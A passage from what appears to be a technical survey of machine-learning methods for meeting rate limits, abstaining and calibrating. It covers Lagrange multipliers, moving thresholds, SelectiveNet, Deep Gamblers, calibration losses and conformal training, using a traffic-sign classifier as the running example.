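Here w stands for the weights, R for the average loss on the main task, and ω for the smoothed safety score. ω could be the rate of false "stop" readings, a gap in error rates between groups of people, a penalty for abstaining, or a distance between two datasets. Each training step uses the gradient ∇R + λ∇ω and takes little more computation than a step of ordinary training.

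This formula does not include the 1% limit. The developers choose λ, train, measure the false "stop" rate, and try another λ if the rate is unacceptable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the problems with this approach. In one example, a network had to have at least half of its weights set to zero, and finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Every penalty weight they tried either left the average below 70% or pushed it higher than necessary and reduced accuracy.

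Sometimes no value of λ works. The paper's example has a single weight x between 0 and π/2, a task loss of cos x and a safety score of sin x that must not exceed a limit, say 0.5. The best permitted answer is x = π/6, with a task loss of 0.87. But cos x + λ sin x is always lowest at one end of the range. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the safety score is 1, over the limit. For any λ above 1, it is at x = 0, where the safety score is 0 and the task loss is 1. When R and ω are both convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the weights, a suitable λ exists, but these functions are seldom convex for neural networks.

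Ramirez and colleagues also raise an objection about accountability, which seems at least as important. Anyone reading the specification can see that a team has relaxed a limit from 1% to 3%, but lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 looks like routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, which have no limit to violate, but object to using them for requirements.

### Raising the weight while the limit is broken

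The alternative is to state the limit ε and let the training procedure find λ, which is now called a Lagrange multiplier. The problem becomes

minimise over w, maximise over λ ≥ 0: R(w) + λ(ω(w) − ε)

and training alternates between two updates:

1. λ ← max(0, λ + η(ω(w) − ε)), where η is a step size.
2. w ← w − η′∇(R(w) + λω(w)), an ordinary gradient step with its own step size η′.

With a limit of 1%, a current rate of 3% and η = 10, each update raises λ by 0.2. If the rate falls to 0.5%, each update lowers λ by 0.05, which shifts training back toward the main task. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. In the 70% example, this method reached the target with a wide range of step sizes. It also solved the cosine example, but only when Ramirez and colleagues damped the changes in λ.

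Eban and colleagues had applied the idea to recall at a fixed precision. A precision of at least 90% means nine true positives for every false one, TP ≥ 9FP. Write L⁺ for the total hinge loss on the stop signs, L⁻ for the total on other signs and N⁺ for the number of stop signs. Substituting the bounds for the counts gives

minimise over w and t, maximise over λ ≥ 0: L⁺ + λ(9L⁻ + L⁺ − N⁺)

Every term is a sum over photographs, so training can use small batches. For a given λ, the formula is a weighted loss, with weight 1 + λ on each stop sign and 9λ on every other sign. Practitioners often reweight classes by hand to better balance precision and recall, and the multiplier λ automates the search for the weights.

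To optimise the whole precision–recall curve, Eban and colleagues add up several such problems, each with its own precision target, threshold and multiplier. Training on this loss instead of cross-entropy raised the area under the curve from 84.6% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the area rose from 82.2% to 83.3%, while accuracy fell by 0.4%. On JFT, an internal Google dataset of over 300 million images, the area rose from 42% to 48%.

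The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive next to the other baseline, an older loss that compares pairs of positive and negative examples to raise AUROC. The older loss gave the same area under the precision–recall curve as the new one. The new loss's main advantage was recall at 95% precision, which was 1.9 points higher. Most of the gain over cross-entropy therefore came from training the model to rank examples, and little came from targeting this metric.

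Later methods improved the update to the multiplier λ by using the true count of errors instead of the smoothed one. They can do this because only the weights need a gradient. TFCO, an open-source library for constrained training, includes this version.

### A threshold that follows the weights

*Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter, 2021) avoids using the multiplier. For almost any set of weights, some threshold produces a false positive rate of exactly 1%. The threshold is therefore a function of the weights, t(w), and the developers can minimise the share of stop signs missed at t(w).

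Let M(w, t) be the smoothed miss rate and F(w, t) the smoothed false positive rate. The function t(w) has no formula, but the implicit function theorem gives its gradient. Since F must stay at 1%,

∇t = −∇F / (∂F/∂t)

and the full gradient of the miss rate is ∇M + (∂M/∂t)∇t, where ∇M and ∇F hold t fixed. Suppose an update would raise the score of every photograph by 0.1. At a fixed threshold, it would catch more stop signs. Here the threshold rises by 0.1 as well, the two terms cancel, and the update earns nothing. Only changes that separate stop signs from other signs lower the loss.

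Each step uses this gradient to adjust the threshold t along with the weights. Because this update is approximate, the method periodically resets t from true counts. In the main experiment, it did so every 1,000 updates, using ten batches of 512 images. At a 1% target, at most about 51 false positives determine the threshold, so it is still a rough estimate.

Kumar and colleagues trained small networks to recognise attributes such as smiling or black hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table shows their published miss rates, averaged over six attributes.

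| False positive rate allowed | Cross-entropy | Multiplier (TFCO) | Moving threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 47.9% | 44.6% |
| 2% | 39.6% | 36.3% | 34.4% |
| 5% | 24.4% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

The moving threshold did best in 23 of the 24 combinations of attribute and limit, and its lead was largest at the strictest limit. On small tabular datasets, its lead was larger when positives were rarer. With 4% positives, the area under the precision–recall curve for recall above 95% was 15.1 for cross-entropy, 20.5 for TFCO and 23.0 for the moving threshold. With 24% positives, all three scored about 40.

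The multiplier method was also erratic. When the target was the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 5%, TFCO scored 65.0 on "smiling", well below the 83.5 from plain cross-entropy.

### Replacing the count exactly

Peng and colleagues avoid smoothing altogether. They give each training example an extra variable u between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's decision. With the model's output a also between 0 and 1, they require

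u + [u + a − 1 − t]₊ − [u + a − t]₊ = 0

where [z]₊ means max(z, 0). As long as a is not exactly t, this equation holds only when u is 1 and a is above t, or u is 0 and a is below t. The variable u therefore equals the count exactly. But the left side has a useful slope when the equation fails. If t = 0.5 and a stop sign has u = 1 but an output of only 0.3, the left side is 0.2, which is how far the output still has to rise.

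The loss then replaces the counts with the sum of the u values and adds λ times the total violation. Unlike the fixed penalty, this term is zero once the requirements are met. The method multiplies λ by a constant after each round. In theory, a large but finite λ is enough to satisfy the requirements.

The tests covered card fraud, medical images of the eye and of bones, and reports of drug side effects. One experiment set a minimum precision of 90%, and another set a minimum recall of 90%. The exact method met the minimum on the training data in all eight cases. TFCO never met the precision minimum, and its training precision in that experiment ranged from 0.5% to 45%.

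The method is still hard to use at scale because it needs an extra variable and a constraint for every training example and processes the whole dataset at each step. For images and text, the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of features from an existing network.

### Ordinary training with a tuned threshold

Developers can instead train with cross-entropy as usual and then choose the threshold that gives the best value of the metric on held-out data, which takes much less work.

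For many metrics, theory supports the cheap method. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, consider every metric that is a ratio of weighted sums of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This includes accuracy, precision, recall and F1. They prove that the best possible classifier only compares the true class probability, P(stop sign | photograph), with a fixed threshold. The metric affects where the threshold lies and nothing else. (In unusual cases, the classifier says "stop" below the threshold instead of above it.)

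For F1, the threshold is half the best achievable F1. F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of real stop signs and the number of "stop" readings. Reading one more photograph as "stop", when it has probability p of being a stop sign, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. The ratio goes up only if 2p is larger than the current F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the classifier should read a photograph as "stop" whenever the probability is above 0.4.

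The true probabilities are unknown, so Koyejo and colleagues split the data, estimate probabilities on one part and pick the threshold on the other. They prove that the result approaches the best possible value as the data grow. Tuning the threshold instead of fixing it at 0.5 raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.57 on a set of handwritten letters and from 0.40 to 0.69 on a set of scenes, but made almost no difference on web pages or news articles.

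Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal (2014), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, reached a similar result in a different way and also compared the tuned threshold with SVMperf, a method that trains directly on the metric. On artificial data with 10% positives, the tuned threshold's score approached the best possible score as the training set grew, but SVMperf's did not. On real data the two performed about equally well, and the tuned threshold was faster.

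The principle goes back to Lewis's work on text classification, according to *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018). *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (Natarajan, Koyejo and colleagues, 2015) proves a version for the expected score on new data. *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) studies problems with more than two classes. *Consistent Plug-in Classifiers for Complex Objectives and Constraints* (Tavker, Ramaswamy and Narasimhan, 2020) adds limits, such as limits on coverage, and solves the problem as a series of ordinary probability estimates with tuned decision rules.

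### When thresholding falls short

The theorem is about true probabilities. Tuning the threshold compensates for estimates that are too high or too low if they still rank the photographs in the right order, but no threshold can correct a wrong order.

Small models are the clearest case. Eban and colleagues give an example dataset in which the most accurate straight line classifies 90% of the points correctly. Shifting this line until it catches 95% of the positives gives a precision of 50%, while a line at a different angle also catches 95% but with a precision of about 65%. Changing the threshold can't produce the second line because it shifts the first without changing its angle. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, give a similar example for F-measures. They also object that the older proofs assume unlimited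 data and unrestricted models, and so provide no guarantee for the model a team actually has.

Their own method, METRO, turns the metric into a weight for each kind of error. Suppose the best achievable F1 is 0.8. Then no classifier can make 2TP − 0.8(2TP + FP + FN) greater than zero, and the best one makes it exactly zero. Since every stop sign is either caught or missed, maximising this expression means minimising 1.2FN + 0.8FP, so a missed stop sign counts one and a half times as much as a false one. With perfect probabilities, these weights lead to the threshold 0.8/(0.8 + 1.2) = 0.4, the same as before. With a limited model, using the weights during training also affects which photographs the model gets right. The developers don't know the 0.8 in advance, so they have to find it as part of the procedure. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning*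 (2026) addresses the problem for examples that can have several labels.

The theorem does not cover some metrics. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that when many inputs share the same probability, applying a threshold to that probability may not give the best geometric mean of the two classes' recall rates. The theorem also does not cover the area under a precision–recall curve, because that area does not depend on the choice of threshold.

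Experiments on real data give mixed support for special losses. The CelebA comparison measures every method at the same false positive rate, so cross-entropy already has a suitable threshold, but it still missed 5.7 percentage points more of the positives at the 1% limit. The evidence for special losses is weaker for F1. Peng and colleagues compared their exact method with class-weighted cross-entropy, adjusting both thresholds on the training data. On the test data, the two methods had equal F1 scores for card fraud (0.77) and eye images (0.59), while the exact method scored higher on drug reports (0.82 to 0.80) and bone images (0.57 to 0.48).

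The fixed-precision results look much stronger, but the baseline may be weak. On card fraud, weighted cross-entropy with an adjusted threshold caught only 16% of the fraud at 90% precision, while the exact method caught 71% at 84% precision. The same weighted loss reached an F1 of 0.77 on the same data in the F1 experiment, compared with 0.28 here, so better tuning might have closed much of the gap.

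For the stop signs, it makes sense to tune a threshold first and use the result as the baseline. A special loss is most likely to beat that baseline if the limit is strict, stop signs are rare or the model is small.

### Failures and their signs

The surrogate can improve while the true metric does not. In the eye-image test, training directly on a sigmoid version of F1 gave a score of 0.42, the worst of nine methods and roughly what a classifier would get by labeling every image diseased. Developers can detect this problem by plotting the surrogate and the true metric together on validation data. If the two diverge, they can try another temperature or select checkpoints by the true metric.

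A model can also meet a limit on the training data but miss it on new data. The exact method of Peng and colleagues met all eight limits in training but only two on test data. On card fraud, where the limit required at least 90% recall, recall fell from 100% in training to 67% in testing. A gap between training and held-out rates reveals the problem, and a training rate exactly at the limit is a warning too. Peng and colleagues suggest training to a stricter limit, such as 95% when 90% is required, or resetting the threshold on a validation set.

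If λ is too small, the false "stop" rate stays close to that of the classifier trained without a penalty. If it is too large, the rate falls far below the limit and the classifier gets worse at its main task. Sometimes a small increase in λ makes the rate jump from the first level to the second, skipping the values near the limit. The trade-off may then have the shape of the cosine example, in which case trying more values won't help. With a multiplier, a λ that keeps rising while the rate stays above the limit suggests that the model can't meet the limit, or that the surrogate makes the limit look impossible to meet.

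Recall is hard to measure in small batches when a class is rare. If 1% of photographs show a stop sign, about 53% of random batches of 64 contain none, and recall in those batches is undefined (zero divided by zero). In most of the others, recall is computed from one or two photographs, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With batches of 512, fewer than 1% contain no stop sign. Developers who can't use larger batches can make sure that each batch includes some stop signs, or keep running totals as Sanyal and colleagues do. Adding extra stop signs makes precision within a batch higher than it would be on the road.

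## Abstention, calibration and prediction sets: trained in or added afterwards

A team can add a confidence threshold, temperature scaling or conformal prediction sets to a traffic-sign classifier after training it. Researchers have also built each of these into training, usually with a surrogate loss and a penalty, and have often reported better results than with the post-hoc version. If a classifier trained to abstain makes fewer errors on the signs it does classify, it may have become better at identifying the photographs it would misclassify, or it may just have become better at classifying signs. In the second case, the team could keep the new classifier and use an ordinary confidence threshold to decide when it abstains.

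### Three heads and a coverage target

For a classifier that can abstain, coverage is the share of photographs it answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. The confidence monitor described earlier had a coverage of 86.5% and a selective error rate of 1.2%. For prediction sets, coverage means the share of sets that contain the true label.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare an ordinary classifier to a student who revises all ten topics for an exam that lets students pick five questions out of ten. A student who revises only the five easiest topics will probably get a better grade. Their network tries to do the same by concentrating on the photographs it is going to answer. It has a shared body and three output branches, called heads:

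- The prediction head names the sign.
- The selection head outputs a score g between 0 and 1, and the network answers when g is above 0.5.
- The auxiliary head also names the sign. It trains on every photograph, and the developers discard it afterwards.

The loss is

L = α [ Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ max(0, c − φ)² ] + (1 − α) L_aux

where ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on photograph i, φ is the average of g, c is the target coverage and L_aux is the auxiliary head's average loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv used λ = 32 and α = 0.5.

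Suppose four photographs have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 80%. Selection scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give a weighted loss of 0.26 and a coverage of 70%, so the penalty adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. Raising the first three scores to 1 brings coverage to 80%, which removes the penalty, and the weighted loss falls to 0.25. Raising only the last score, to 0.6, also removes the penalty, but the weighted loss rises to 0.48. Training therefore pushes the selection head to give high scores to easy photographs and low scores to hard ones.

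Without the auxiliary head, the network would start to ignore hard photographs before its body had learned basic visual features, and would then overfit to the ones it happened to have selected early on.

The coverage penalty does not ensure the target coverage on new data. With a target of 75% on CIFAR-10, the network answered 80% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on g after training, using held-out images. For 75% coverage, they set it so that a quarter of the held-out scores fall below it. This step needs no labels. With 2,000 images, coverage has a 95% probability of falling within about three percentage points of the target.

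In the original tests, SelectiveNet beat a softmax threshold on an ordinary network in almost every comparison. On CIFAR-10, it cut the selective error rate from 4.55% to 4.16% at 95% coverage, and by 24%, from 0.42% to 0.32%, at 70% coverage. On photographs of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, the error rate fell by nearly half, from 0.68% to 0.35%. On SVHN house numbers at 95% coverage, the two methods tied. The relative gains look large partly because so few errors remain. At 70% coverage, the CIFAR-10 difference is about seven errors among 7,000 images.

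In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests, a small mismatch between the coverage a network was trained for and the coverage it was set to did little harm, but a larger one raised the error rate, as the exam analogy suggests. A network trained for 90% coverage and reset to 80% had an error rate of 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for one trained for 80%. When the 90% network was reset to 70%, its error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70%.

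### An extra class for "don't know"

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, use one network for every coverage level. They add an output for abstention next to the ordinary classes and borrow the loss from betting theory. The network spreads a stake over the possible signs and can hold some of it back:

ℓ = −log(p_y + p₀/o)

Here p_y is the probability on the true sign, p₀ is the probability on abstention, and o is the payoff for a correct bet. All the probabilities, including p₀, add up to 1.

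With o = 2, holding back the whole stake gives a loss of log 2 = 0.69 whatever the sign is. Splitting the stake between two equally likely signs gives the same loss, and splitting it among four gives 1.39. The payoff o therefore sets how uncertain the network has to be before abstaining gives a lower loss. If o is below 1, the network should always abstain, and if o is larger than the number of classes, it never should. After training, the developers choose a threshold for p₀ on validation data to get the coverage they want.

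Training with a low payoff, o, can teach a network to abstain on everything. This happened on CIFAR-10 when networks started with o below 6.3. Liu and colleagues avoided it by training with cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data and then switching to the new loss.

At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 0.66%, compared with 0.86% for SelectiveNet and 1.05% for the softmax threshold. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet had the lowest error rate of the three at 0.32%, compared with 0.42% for the threshold and 0.43% for Deep Gamblers.

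But Deep Gamblers also made fewer errors when neither network abstained, 6.12% compared with 6.79% for the ordinary network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. One rough way to adjust for it is to compare how much abstaining reduced each network's error rate. Abstaining on 20% of the images cut the error rate by a factor of about 9 for Deep Gamblers and 6.5 for the softmax threshold. Abstaining on 30% cut it by factors of 14 and 16, respectively. By this measure, Deep Gamblers was better at selecting which images to abstain on at 20% and slightly worse at 30%.

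### Swapping the selector

A cleaner test keeps the trained network and changes only the rule for abstaining. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues did this in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) by ignoring SelectiveNet's selection head and thresholding the prediction head's softmax instead. The table gives the error rates they reported at 80% coverage on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Network | Rule for abstaining | Selective error rate |
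|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | Its selection head | 6.00% |
| SelectiveNet | Softmax threshold | 4.47% |
| Ordinary classifier | Softmax threshold | 4.99% |

The last two rows use the same rule, so the difference of 0.52 points comes from the network. The first two rows use the same network, and the learned head is 1.53 points worse than the threshold. SelectiveNet's training produced a better classifier, but using its selection head lost more than the better classifier gained. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reported success of such methods came from classifiers that generalise better, and owed little to the proposed selection mechanisms. On CIFAR-10, the differences were marginal.

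Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*. The selection head learns from the losses on training photographs. Late in training, a large network gets nearly all of these right, so the losses are all small and carry little information about which new photographs will be hard. In their own run of SelectiveNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the network got 9% wrong when it answered only the 10% of images with the highest selection scores. Selecting the 10% with a softmax threshold instead reduced the same network's error rate to 1.1%.

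### Training the head on the softmax signal

Mishra and colleagues respond by teaching the head to follow the softmax. They add a term to SelectiveNet's loss:

μ (g − (max p)^γ)²

where max p is the largest softmax probability, and μ and γ are settings that the developers choose. The gradient works in both directions. It pulls the selection score towards the softmax confidence, and it also pulls the confidence towards the selection score, which changes the classifier.

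A head that learned this target perfectly would accept the same photographs as a softmax threshold, because raising max p to a power does not change the order of the photographs. Any advantage must therefore come from changes to the classifier or from differences between the head's output and its target.

The table shows error rates at 50% coverage.

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, own head | SelectiveNet, softmax | SYNC, own head | SYNC, softmax |
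|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 15.5% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 15.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the new term largely repairs the head, bringing it about level with SelectiveNet's softmax threshold. On ImageNet-100, the repaired head beats both thresholds at this coverage, but SelectiveNet's threshold does better when the network classifies only 10% or 20% of the images. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

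One reason for caution is that the repair depends heavily on γ. On CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage, the head's error rate was about 6% with γ = 0.5 but 12.8% with γ = 2.5, which is worse than SelectiveNet's 10.9%. The CIFAR-100 row of the table uses γ = 0.5 for the head and γ = 2.5 for the threshold, so its two SYNC columns come from different networks. Another reason is that the tables of selective error rates omit an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold, which had beaten SelectiveNet's own head in the test by Feng and colleagues. The ordinary classifier appears only at full coverage, where its error rate on ImageNet-100 was 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for SYNC. This suggests that SYNC improves the classifier, but it does not show how much the improved selection adds.

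### Abstention methods on 44 datasets

Most papers on abstention test a handful of methods on a few image datasets. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven coverage targets from 70% to 99%. They tuned each method's settings, set its threshold on a calibration set, and resampled the test set 100 times to measure uncertainty. To make results comparable across easy and hard datasets, they divided each error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

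An ensemble of ten networks trained from different starting points ranked first at every coverage target. It abstains when the networks' average softmax confidence is low. On datasets with more than two classes, at 70% coverage, its error rate was 11.7% of the majority-class rate, compared with 12.7% for the runner-up, a plain softmax threshold on one network, and 25.6% for the worst method. On two-class datasets, the ensemble and the plain threshold were both at about 36%, while Deep Gamblers was at 56%.

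These rankings are averages, and most differences were not statistically significant. The ensemble was tied with about half or more of the other methods at every target. Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet with its own head were significantly worse than the top methods in at least one comparison, while the plain softmax threshold and SelectiveNet with a softmax threshold never were. This agrees with the result from Feng and colleagues.

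Abstaining can also hide a problem with rare classes. On seven two-class datasets where the smaller class made up at most a quarter of the cases, most methods abstained on that class disproportionately often. At 70% coverage, its share of the cases SelectiveNet accepted was 0.375 times its share of the data, so a class that made up 10% of the data would make up 3.75% of the accepted cases. Eleven of the 18 methods more than halved the rare class's share. Only two methods, which choose their rejections to protect AUROC, kept it nearly constant.

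Some teams have a limit on errors instead of a coverage target. Pugnana and colleagues also tested a procedure that picks the threshold so that the selective error rate should stay below a limit with 99.9% probability. It worked when the limits were loose. At the strictest limit, a tenth of the majority-class error rate, selective error rates averaged about a third of the limit for the best methods but were about three times the limit for the worst.

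The benchmark used one network architecture per dataset and included no text data. It resampled only the test set, so its error bars omit variation between training runs. It is still much broader than the tests in the original papers, and its results give little reason to train a selection head.

For the traffic signs, the obvious starting point is the most accurate classifier available, with a threshold on its softmax score. An ensemble is probably worth having if the car can run ten networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on abstention, lists related methods that need less computation, such as combining copies of the weights saved during one training run. The softmax score can be poor for a particular network, but fixing this doesn't necessarily require retraining. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) reports that a simple change to how confidence is computed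 raised one trained image classifier's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.77 to 0.87.

### Losses that discourage overconfidence

Cross-entropy loss falls as the probability a network gives the correct sign approaches 1. Once the network classifies nearly all its training photographs correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident, even if its accuracy on new photographs stays the same. Calibration losses are designed to prevent this.

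Label smoothing changes the training targets. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1, and each of the other nine has a target of 0.01. The loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, and greater confidence increases it. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability on the correct class. With γ = 2, a photograph with p = 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.01 and one with p = 0.5 by 0.25, so photographs that the network already classifies confidently have little effect on training. Other methods penalise the calibration error itself. Computing that error normally requires sorting predictions into bins by confidence, which has no useful gradient, so these methods assign each prediction partly to several bins.

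An uncalibrated network is a weak baseline for such losses, since temperature scaling takes so little compute. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Calibration in One Go*. They trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image network, from scratch on three datasets. The table gives accuracy and average cross-entropy (lower is better) on test images. The last row shows their own method, which trains the network and its calibrator together.

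| Method | SVHN accuracy | SVHN loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 95.8% | 0.32 | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling | 95.8% | 0.19 | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 96.0% | 0.23 | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| Joint training | 95.8% | 0.16 | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

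Label smoothing does better than the uncalibrated network on all three datasets. It does worse than temperature scaling on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but better on CIFAR-100. Its advantage over ordinary training therefore depends mostly on leaving the ordinary network uncalibrated.

A team could also apply temperature scaling to the network trained with label smoothing. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, cite a 2021 finding by Wang and colleagues that regularised networks, whose training discourages extreme confidence, tend to be better calibrated at first but gain less from post-hoc calibration, though they note that this finding came from a limited number of cases. A plausible reason is that label smoothing pulls a clear photograph and a slightly dirty one towards the same probability of 0.91. If the network then gives both the same output, no temperature can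 separate them.

A team comparing calibration losses should therefore fit a temperature to every network before ranking them. It should also use its own data. Tao and colleagues measured the calibration of 117,702 trained networks and found that an architecture's rank on CIFAR-10 was almost no help in predicting its rank on CIFAR-100. Ranks on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet were uncorrelated, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks the correlation was negative.

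### A calibrator that learns more slowly

Developers usually finish training the network before they fit the calibrator. Kalampalikis and colleagues argue that this order misses a chance to make calibration easier. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and some may be easier to calibrate than others, but a calibrator fitted after training has no influence on which one training finds.

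They treat the problem as a game with a leader and a follower. The calibrator is the leader, and the network is the follower, which adapts quickly to whatever the calibrator does. In practice, each training step works like this:

1. The network processes a batch of training photographs, and the calibrator adjusts its outputs.
2. The algorithm computes the cross-entropy of the adjusted outputs and a single set of gradients.
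3. It updates the network's weights with one learning rate (step size) and the calibrator's parameters with a smaller one.

The calibrator can be a single temperature, a matrix or several layers. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend using the network's own final layer, trained with a lower learning rate than the rest. This adds no parameters and needs no calibration set, but there is one more learning rate to choose.

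Both updates lower the same loss on the same photographs, so the scheme has the same minimum as ordinary training and differs only in the steps it takes towards it. Any improvement in calibration depends on the weights the network ends up with, and has to be tested for each new network. An easy check is to fit a temperature on held-out data. If the best temperature is far from 1, the joint training has left the network overconfident or underconfident.

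In the table above, joint training beats temperature scaling on SVHN, matches it on CIFAR-10 and beats it by a wide margin on CIFAR-100. However, accuracy also rose by more than five points on CIFAR-100, which lowers cross-entropy even if calibration is no better. CIFAR-10 is a better test of calibration because the two networks have similar accuracy, and joint training had no advantage there.

Kalampalikis and colleagues also paired each post-hoc calibrator with a joint version that had the same number of parameters. The joint versions generally matched or beat their post-hoc counterparts. The one clear exception was on CIFAR-10, where post-hoc matrix scaling was the best method, with a loss of 0.28 and an accuracy of 90.7%. The researchers suggest that it benefited from seeing held-out data. On CIFAR-100, where the matrix has 10,100 parameters instead of 110, the post-hoc fit failed to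 converge, while the joint version trained without trouble. Kalampalikis and colleagues used plain matrix scaling, without the penalty on extra parameters that Berta and colleagues added to deal with small calibration sets.

With a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the post-hoc versions did better than the jointly trained ones. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a loss of 0.76 when applied after training and 0.81 when trained jointly, while matrix scaling had losses of 0.74 and 0.81. The slow final layer had a loss of 0.76 and the highest accuracy of the group, at 75.0%.

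### Joint calibration under shift

The joint method performs less well on altered images. On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as noise and blur, the network with the slow final layer was 68.8% accurate, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Its loss was 1.57, compared with 1.19 for temperature scaling, 1.03 for label smoothing and 0.84 for post-hoc matrix scaling. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy went from more than five points above the ordinary network's to nearly two points below when the images were corrupted, although its loss was still lower than with temperature scaling. On rotated house numbers, it had a lower loss than temperature scaling but was again slightly less accurate, and post-hoc matrix scaling was better in both loss and accuracy.

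Building calibration into training did not make these networks more robust. The joint method was somewhat better than temperature scaling at separating familiar images from those of other datasets on SVHN (AUROC of 96.6% compared with 95.3%) and CIFAR-10 (87.0% compared with 85.1%), but worse on CIFAR-100 (68.5% compared with 73.2%).

The strongest practical argument for joint calibration may come from networks that do many tasks at once. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained one to recognise 40 facial attributes in CelebA. Post-hoc calibration required a separate calibrator for each attribute, while the joint method needed none. The joint method had better accuracy and a better Brier score than temperature scaling on 32 of the 40 attributes, but the average gains were small. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.8%, and the Brier score improved from 0.15 to 0.14.

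### Conformal training on one batch

Split conformal prediction guarantees how often a set contains the true sign, but says nothing about how large the sets will be. A set with twelve candidate signs is of little use to a car. Conformal training tries to make the sets smaller by imitating the whole conformal procedure inside every training step. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*. With a batch of 100 photographs and an error target of 10%, one step looks roughly like this:

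1. Split the batch into 50 photographs for calibration and 50 for prediction.
2. For each calibration photograph, compute 1 minus the probability of the true sign. The threshold τ is the 46th smallest of these scores. A smooth form of sorting replaces the exact one, so that τ depends gradually on several nearby scores.
3. For each prediction photograph, give every sign k a soft membership σ((τ − sₖ)/T), where sₖ is 1 minus the probability of sign k, σ is the sigmoid and T sets how steep it is.
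4. Add up the memberships to get a soft set size, and penalise the amount by which it exceeds 1. A further term can penalise sets that leave out the true sign.
5. Update the weights with the gradient of the total, including the part that passes through τ.

Suppose τ is 0.7, so a sign needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be in the set, and the classifier gives three signs probabilities of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12. The real set contains only the first sign. With T = 0.1, the soft memberships are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.14, which makes a soft size of 1.54 and a penalty of 0.54. Most of the gradient goes to the second sign, which is close enough to the threshold that a small change in its probability could alter the set.

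The steepness has to be chosen carefully when there are many classes. If the classifier recognises 43 signs, of which three are plausible and the other 40 have a probability of almost zero, each of those 40 still has a soft membership of about 0.05. Together they add 1.9 to the soft size, more than the three plausible signs combined, so T has to be smaller.

Step 5 matters because the threshold moves with the scores, as in the moving-threshold method of Kumar and colleagues. The network can therefore make its sets smaller only by separating true signs from false ones more clearly.

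### What the smaller sets are compared with

The true coverage of a threshold set from 50 photographs typically differs from 90% by about four percentage points, so the network is trained against a threshold that changes from batch to batch. With an error target of 1%, 50 photographs are too few to set a threshold at all.

Two papers from 2025 try to fix weaknesses of this kind. Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues, in *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training*, learn the threshold during training instead of re-estimating it from each batch. They report sets about 20% smaller than those from the best earlier conformal training method. Jia, Shi and colleagues, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, weight each training example by the rank of its true label among the classifier's guesses, instead of using a soft membership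 function. They use the rank because its expected value limits the expected set size, and they report a reduction in set size of about 21%. The two papers share several authors, so an independent test would be useful.

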